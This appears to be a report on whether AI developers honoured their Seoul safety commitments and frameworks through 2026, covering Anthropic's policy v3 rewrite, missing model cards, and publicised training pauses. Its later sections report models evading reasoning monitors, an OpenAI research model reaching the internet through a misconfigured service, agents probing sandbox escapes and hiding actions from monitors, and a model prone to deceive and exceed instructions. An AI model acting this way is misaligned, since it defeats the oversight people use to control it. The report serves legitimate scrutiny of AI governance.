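Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

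Anthropic's earlier promise to pause already had an exception, the marginal-risk clause in version 2.2, but that clause was a footnote and left the general promise in place. In version 3.0, the exception replaced the general promise, and Anthropic must delay only if its competitors are either far behind or all behaving well.

The footnote also weakens the argument about competition, because it already covered the situation Anthropic says it fears. Version 3.0 adds an answer for safeguards that no company can provide alone. That is a real problem for Anthropic, but the signatories had already agreed in Seoul to halt in such cases.

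The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that SaferAI cites, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. SaferAI is wary of standards that depend on competitors, but it suggests that companies may need some way to coordinate. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion, and thinks third parties should decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

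Some critics object to what Anthropic is trying to build as well as to its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. The Swedish site also reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

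### Whether version 3.0 still satisfies paragraph IV

Under paragraph IV, a company may continue with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide under version 3.0 whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If their case relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic could therefore proceed with a model that falls short of its own recommendations for the industry, as long as it explained why.

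Both of its promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could double the pace of AI progress. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. What it must do depends on its competitors:

- If no competitor will soon have a comparable model, Anthropic delays for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with a comparable model has strong evidence of safety, Anthropic delays until it matches them.
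- If four competitors have such evidence and a fifth does not, Anthropic has made no promise to delay.

The last of these seems the most likely, since a single careless competitor is enough to bring it about.

The promises don't cover most biological risks either. For a model that could help a beginner make a known weapon but couldn't double the pace of AI research, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. If attackers found a reliable way around those protections, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to withdraw the model unless interim measures worked, but version 3.0 has no such requirement.

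Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its promises don't cover. Anthropic may well mean this, but companies that didn't sign the Seoul commitments are also free to consider pausing.

On a plain reading, version 3.0 no longer satisfies paragraph IV. Anthropic's best defence is the evolution rule, in which the signatories agreed that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" could change. Halting might count as one of those approaches, and Anthropic has explained at length why it changed its approach to halting.

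The wording allows that defence, but accepting it would leave very little of the pledge, because a company could drop any of the eight paragraphs by publishing a good enough explanation. The rule also refers to "the evolving state of the science", and only the first of Anthropic's three reasons is mainly scientific. The other two concern politics and what one company can manage alone. It seems more natural to read the rule as letting companies change how they keep their promises without releasing them from those promises. Anthropic did not mention the Seoul commitments in its announcement, so its preferred reading is unclear.

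### Learning or weakening

Anthropic followed the evolution rule much better than Google DeepMind or xAI, yet it made the biggest retreat. A company's openness about a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the change was good, though it does let other people judge.

SaferAI explains why it is difficult to interpret revisions to a framework without a record of changes. A company might remove a number because it proved misleading or because a new model was about to exceed it, and the published text would look the same in both cases. An outsider who sees only that "will" has become "may" can't tell whether the company's practice changed, and the company may even have tightened its internal procedures while simplifying the public document.

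Anthropic's change log shows how useful a record of changes can be. In version 3.1, an update Anthropic described as "mostly clarificatory", the company clarified that its AI research threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. This reading makes the threshold harder to reach, because progress also depends on things such as computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the overall pace.

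Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again. Anthropic says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the two effects might continue to cancel out and progress might not accelerate. This reasoning makes sense, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But both clarifications favored a company approaching the threshold, and readers can see that pattern only because Anthropic logged each change with its reasons.

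Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its framework, but not for 3.0, where readers would most want one. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy might have been unreadable, but a table would have shown what happened to each old promise.

Anthropic comes closer to this with its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal from February 2026 was for Anthropic to find ways around its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The page gives the original deadline of 1 January 2027, the date Anthropic says it met the goal (6 October 2026) and the date it took the goal off the roadmap. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also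 has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

Any of the twelve companies could keep a record like this with almost no effort. A company could still weaken its framework, but it would have to do so publicly and give a reason that others could dispute.

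## Whether the companies kept to their frameworks in practice

Outsiders can check a company's conduct most easily on the day it releases a model, when they can see whether it has published its test results. It is harder for them to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They seldom hear that a company has halted a model unless the company or its staff talk about it.

### Missing and late model cards

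xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as SaferAI noted, it had committed to share its test results. Its only framework at the time was the February draft, so it might have argued that it had not settled its own rules yet. That would be a poor excuse, because the Seoul promise of public transparency had applied to xAI since May 2024.

Google attracted far more criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released a preview on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Two weeks later Google still hadn't published a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate the Seoul commitments. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. Fortune (2025) noted in August that one AI governance expert had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". According to TIME, Google took more than a month to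 publish detailed information on its safety tests.

The pledge does not mention model cards and sets no deadline for reporting, so a card that came three weeks late does not clearly break paragraph VII. Google's silence about outside testing is harder to defend, because in paragraph VIII it had promised to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing its models' risks. Google had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, but would not confirm whether any government body had tested this one.

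In July 2025, the British technology ministry received a parliamentary question asking for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was discussing the frameworks with every major developer, but neither statement was an assessment of what Google had done (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

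Sixty British parliamentarians took a firmer line on 29 August, when they signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reports that they wanted the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing and to give a specific timeline for its safety evaluations.

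Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion to the contrary was "inaccurate". It now added that Britain's institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5, but did not say when. If the institute got access only after 25 March, its tests could not have informed the decision to release the model.

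The parliamentarians singled out Google DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch had rated Meta far lower for risk assessment. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British politicians could reasonably expect it to listen to them. For a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, the company published a separate report on how it had applied its framework.

### Thresholds the companies treated as crossed

Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for biological and similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under its policy. OpenAI made similar precautionary decisions, treating its ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber capabilities in February 2026.

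These cases are decent evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do. Both companies applied the safeguards even though stricter filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, and even though they could have argued that their models fell short of the vague thresholds. OpenAI had also prepared for the biology rating. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it set out its plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

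But neither company had to give up a release, because each launched its model with safeguards that it considered good enough. These decisions tested the promise in paragraph III to mitigate risks. They are little evidence of what either company would have done if its safeguards had fallen short.

Grok 4 is a worse case. SaferAI notes that the model exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's February draft, and xAI released it anyway. The safeguards may have been adequate, and xAI had not yet adopted the draft as policy. Without a model card, though, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the company had noticed the result or strengthened its safeguards in response.

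### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's rules for a Critical model are stricter, and they first mattered on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company began rolling out the model two days later.

A model can be rated Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself, or if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

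Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did well again, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In a test led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page.

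| OpenAI's rule for a Critical model | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new security controls and continued the rest. Described the required safeguards on 1 September |
| Apply safeguards during development, even if it plans no release | Isolated the test environments, restricted network access and monitored Astra wherever it acted as an agent |
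| Release only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judged on 1 September that the safeguards did so. Limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first |

The rule on halting, read literally, hardly applied, because OpenAI never had a model rated Critical without published requirements for it. OpenAI described the necessary safeguards in the same post in which it gave Astra that rating.

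A stricter reading would count from 7 August. By then OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical but had not published a Critical standard. It kept training the model wherever the new controls were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says that some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements while a "significant number" of workloads remained paused.

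This reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a model can be dangerous before the paperwork is finished. But OpenAI's rule applies once a model reaches the threshold, and the company acted before it was sure the model had. OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its framework. Whether it also fulfilled the framework's purpose depends on how good the interim controls were, and the main evidence about them comes from OpenAI.

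The Critical standard is also vague. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for serious cyberattacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may stop the rest, but OpenAI gives no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% meets the standard comfortably or only barely.

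OpenAI justified the release by citing its own safeguards and did not invoke the marginal-risk clause. It also accepted some commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the system card, in which OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and thezvi gives the company credit for admitting this.

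The card reports that in some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI relies on such monitors to catch misbehavior by its models. It released the model anyway, which its framework allows if its leaders judge the remaining protections sufficient.

### The pauses of 2026

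Paragraph IV covers models whose risks a company cannot keep below a threshold, but most of the halts that became public in 2026 had other causes.

| What stopped | What triggered it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security controls | A published threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out | From 7 August. Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Each piece of work could resume once it met the controls |
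| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and, by one account, the possible Critical rating | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | An incident on 20 September | 11 days | Repairs, tighter networks and better monitoring |
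| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Indefinite | Nothing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Probably incidents during testing | Several weeks | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard that it set itself | At least six weeks, from November to January | Planned improvements in security and alignment |
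| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Filters against misuse that needed improvement | Still in force on 30 November | Better filters, when they are ready |

**The August pause.** Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In its 18 August post, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it said only that the pause came after the incident. Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the incident and reported that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

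The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, because most of the requirements for a High model apply to its release and this harm came from a test. OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved Critical, and it believes the safeguards in its products would have prevented the break-in. The models ran without those safeguards because the company expected them to stay inside a sealed test environment.

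OpenAI said the changes that followed brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work.

**The September pause.** On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool didn't help, so it tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that a misconfigured service for translating web addresses forwarded its messages to the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot.

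OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone cancelled it manually about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, the new procedure failed soon after OpenAI described it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

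OpenAI also halted other work on its most capable models. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments. OpenAI had left its models indirectly connected to a few services for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

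OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, once it had made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no trivial route to the internet that they could also hide from the monitors, which is a narrower claim than that they could not escape. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and intends to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

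A week after the escape, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

This is the strongest known case of a company giving up a product because of a safety test. But the decision is hard to trace to a published threshold. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas, none of which measures deception. OpenAI had said on 1 September that a model with Astra's cyber skills needs a very high standard of alignment, so it may have counted good behaviour as one of the safeguards for a Critical model. It had not published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra would need.

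Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI could have released the model after seeing the same results, and the framework would have given outsiders little basis for objecting.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency had reported that the company admitted its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Those breaches are the most likely reason for these measures.

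Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had decided that its next generation of models needed better security for their weights and better alignment than it could provide at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Pretraining would begin in January at the earliest, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

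Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to pause, so it had no obvious duty to delay a model. Nine months later it delayed one on its own, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

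In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay shows that a company can slow down alone for a limited time, but not whether Anthropic would accept an open-ended halt, which paragraph IV would require if no safeguard worked.

Anthropic's pause on some new releases is closer to what the companies promised in Seoul, because Anthropic is withholding models while it improves safeguards against misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, though Anthropic had updated its top models earlier in November. But the pause applies only to release, and paragraph IV also covers development.

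### Who can confirm a halt

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pretraining delay happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic itself decides when its security is ready. The article also notes that Anthropic's paying customers lost little, since Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November.

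Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. It wrote that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because a false statement in it could bring legal trouble, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But it doesn't establish how long the company would otherwise have waited or whether a shortage of computing power also contributed.

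The independent AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when The Straits Times reported on the review in October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

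Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to get access similar to an employee's. They could confirm when a training run starts and whether staff observe the 14-day rule, but they would need permission to report what they find.

OpenAI has meanwhile added its own checks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not guarantee that the group will see each one.

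The known halts are also a biased sample. Companies have good reason to publicise a pause that makes them look responsible, but little reason to announce that they considered pausing and carried on. They may also have dropped dangerous models without telling anyone, which would make their record better than it looks. Counting public pauses therefore doesn't show how often a company stopped when its framework required it to.

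This problem may get worse, because a model that is never released may never get a public system card. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control, and that the public might never get some of them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt. Anthropic says that keeping a model in-house does not remove its risks.
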